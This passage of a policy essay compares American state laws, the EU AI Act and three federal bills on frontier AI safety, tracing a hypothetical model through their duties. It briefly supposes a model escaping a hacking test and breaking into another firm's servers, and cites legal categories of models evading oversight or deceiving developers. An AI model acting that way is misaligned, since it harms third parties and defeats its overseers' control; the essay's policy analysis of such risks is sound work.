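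The evidence supports the first premise. OpenAI released Astra 86 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Mowshowitz partly blamed competition from Astra for Anthropic's disappointing third quarter. In Epoch AI's spring comparison of hacking ability, the two companies' models were also only a few months apart relative to the trend.

The second premise is true only of some delays. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, yet Karpf still described the company as winning in September. Anthropic could bear that delay partly because its own researchers had the model throughout. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the autumn and remained a leading developer. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", but if it slows capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic loses little of its technical lead.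 It could still lose sales if the finished product arrives weeks late. The premise is most likely to be true when a leading company stops its capabilities research for several months, which none has done.

Companies can delay for weeks on their own to do extra security work, and Sacks was right that they need nobody's permission. To slow down for many months, they would need some assurance that competitors were doing the same.

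The assurance the companies need depends on whether Axios was right to call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has said that it expects to slow down if other leading developers verifiably do so. If all the companies would really do the same, verification would be enough, and embedded evaluators could provide much of it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would race ahead even if it were certain that the others had slowed, so the limits would also need penalties, which the Accord lacks.

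The argument also rests on the assumption that the world is worse off when a cautious company falls behind. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used invented odds to illustrate this, arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60% when somebody else does, Anthropic should not stop alone. That conclusion depends entirely on the gap between the two odds. The companies cannot all be right that AI would go better if they led, but each has a reason to believe it.

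## Laws that attach duties to capability levels

A shared limit needs legal penalties if companies expect their rivals to break it. No American law limits the speed of frontier development, but three states have passed laws requiring large developers to have safety frameworks, and California can fine a company that violates its own framework. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use "the same core regulatory template".

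Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Under all these laws, companies set their own danger thresholds.

### One model under four sets of rules

A hypothetical developer earns $2 billion in 2026 and begins training a model that autumn. The training eventually takes 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. On 1 February 2027, internal tests show that the model has crossed the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons. Staff start using it widely on 1 March, twenty partners get it on 1 April, and anyone can buy it from 1 June.

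The developer's first legal duty arises long before the tests. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission would therefore hear about this model in 2026, before anyone knew what it could do.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to a company once it starts training such a model. The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Illinois also uses $500 million, and New York adopted the same figure to replace an earlier test based on computing costs, as National Law Review's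 *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

Computing power is a poor guide to danger because better methods can produce the same ability with less computing. But a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts. If a duty began only when tests found a dangerous ability, a developer could delay it by testing less. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

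On 1 February the model crosses the threshold. SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework it has already published, though it doesn't have to tell anyone that day. If it promised to finish certain security work before training the model further, it must do so, but if it promised only to "consider" additional measures, it only has to consider them. The EU code goes a little further, since signatories may continue to develop, use or sell a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, although they write the acceptance criteria themselves.

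Wide internal use begins on 1 March. SB 53 requires the framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. By default, summaries are due every three months, so this one might not arrive until the model is on general sale, and the company may propose a different "reasonable schedule". The summary is confidential and exempt from public records requests. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that Illinois requires similar summaries for its own emergency agency.

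California law requires the developer to publish a transparency report on 1 April, when partners get the model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. General release on 1 June has the fewest new legal consequences of any step, though it attracts the most public attention. It adds no new duties in California unless the company has substantially modified the model since April.

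### What counts as deployment

When a duty to report at deployment applies depends on how deployment is defined. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google had let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until some weeks later. It had described the March version as experimental, and it said it was fulfilling its commitments. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

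Treating an experimental release as a deployment seems the better reading, because a person who misuses an experimental model can do as much harm as one who misuses a finished product. SB 53 largely adopts this reading. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still try to describe a public preview as a test, but that would be hard to defend if millions of people were using the model for their own work.

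The same definition would have avoided much of the argument about when Anthropic "publicly" deployed Claude Mythos Preview. Under SB 53 a deployment doesn't have to be public, so giving the model to the twenty partners in the example counts as one. A case like Mythos would still raise the question of whether partners received the model mainly to evaluate it or mainly to use it on their own software.

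### Incidents that fall outside the definition

Suppose that in May the model escapes from a hacking test and breaks into another company's servers, roughly as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* puts New York's deadline at 72 hours, and Illinois has the same deadline.

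The company might not have to report this break-in to California at all. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

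Nobody was hurt in the imagined break-in, which rules out the first and third. The second doesn't apply either, because it involves a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth might apply, but it excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". The company could argue that this exclusion covers the break-in because it had told the model to hack, though a prosecutor could reply that it had not told the model to deceive anyone. An event that led OpenAI to pause some of its training could therefore fall outside the law's main reporting duty.

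### From a promise to a legal duty

SB 53 makes a voluntary framework enforceable. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A misleading claim about a model's dangerous abilities therefore carries legal risk even if the company has no shareholders to sue it.

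Finding a violation is harder. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This provision would not protect a researcher who took the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

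Illinois tries to fill the gap by requiring annual audits by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit duty starts in January 2028, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit duty would start at least eleven months after the imagined model crossed the threshold. The auditors will check only whether the company did what it said it would do. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law, SB 315, to securities law because it requires disclosure without giving the state the power to say which models are good or bad.

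New York dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. This authority may matter more than the audit requirement, because the department could eventually demand more precise frameworks without waiting for the legislature.

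The American fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for the imagined company would be $60 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, and the US federal government has so far had to improvise one from export controls.

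### Why a company might loosen its thresholds

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the framework requires the imagined company to hold its model back until the safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, and that the delay would cost $200 million. Breaking the promise would cost $80 million in lost trust, plus the fine. Rewriting the promise beforehand would cost the least, at $50 million from criticism.

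| Choice | Cost if the fine is $1 million | Cost if the fine is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | $200 million | $200 million |
| Break it | $81 million | $1,080 million |
| Rewrite it first | $50 million | $50 million |

The larger fine makes keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it, but rewriting it is still cheapest. Raising fines therefore doesn't solve the problem while the company controls the text, but a minimum standard that the company can't rewrite would.

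SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the 30 days run from the change, so the imagined company could raise its threshold on 2 February and publish its justification in early March, after its staff had started using the model.

Companies can also keep their enforceable promises separate from their voluntary ones, as OpenAI did when it left its promise to stop developing a Critical model out of its compliance policy. This is what one would expect given the incentive to limit legal duties, though it doesn't prove OpenAI's motive. OpenAI could fairly answer that if every voluntary promise became a legal duty, companies would stop making ambitious ones.

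*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends letting the companies write the first draft. It argues that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on the companies' technical expertise and gives government a way to check their claims, which produces evidence for later laws. One contributor to the report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. The argument is still reasonable for 2025, when nobody had a tested standard to put into law. It gets weaker as incidents accumulate, and the report itself says that SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject.

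### Three federal bills

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model's hacking abilities helped start the federal effort. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back an AI bill that would override state laws. LawAI reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, agreed to support one and said the announcement had motivated her. The two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026.

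By 4 December, Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte formally signed on. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who tests the models and what happens if the government does nothing.

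| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| What the model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who can delay a release | The government, by blocking a dangerous model | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking an unacceptably dangerous model |
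| Republican backing | None formally | None | One sponsor, Maloy |

Under the MONITOR Act, the imagined company could not release its model in June without approval, even if approval were late only because officials were slow. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to intervene. The SAFE AI Act would apply to the model earliest, because evaluators would test it before staff began using it in March.

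The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses pace. It would let CAISI make companies set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, so the owner of the servers in the May break-in could sue the developer.

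The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed loose thresholds differently. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. A company could no longer write any framework it liked. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that definition to justify a very large risk, so the amount of risk allowed would depend heavily on who estimated the benefits.

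The July bill also treated loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one was hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praised this but concluded that the government would still "only act on large events". Officials would probably learn of the imagined break-in under this definition, though they might have no power to respond.

Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it already was. Six weeks later, Amodei published principles that would let the government block a model. The company may have changed its position under criticism, or the draft may never have included everything the company would accept. Either way, lawmakers have reason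 to compare a company's essays with the legislative text it promotes.

### The main objections

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about another Senate proposal, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law is worthwhile only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. All three federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Encode AI had asked the Senate for this in September, warning it not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

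For now, companies can comply with the patchwork of state laws fairly easily. The laws share a template, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. SB 53 lets a developer satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard, if the state has designated that standard as equivalent or stricter. Londono's objection will become stronger if New York's regulator writes its own detailed rules and other states do the same.

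A second dispute is over who should write the standards. The coalition wanted government to set binding standards and require independent tests before both internal and external deployment. Rep. Sara Jacobs makes the same case: "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that specialists outside government can keep up with the technology better than a statute can, and that Commerce should intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Private verifiers may well be quicker, but they need customers, and developers would prefer lenient verifiers. The July bill anticipated this by requiring Congress's auditors to report annually on whether the verifiers remained independent.

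Requiring approval before release risks the political favouritism that critics saw in the Trump administration's handling of GPT-5.6. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising that approach. A statute could be an improvement if it published its criteria and let companies appeal. But it would also make the approval power permanent, and a future official could use that power against a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

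The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness may be its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If models' time horizons keep doubling about every four months, they will grow more than twentyfold in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model. But until the government's own evaluators started work, the Secretary would depend largely on the developer to learn of an emergency.
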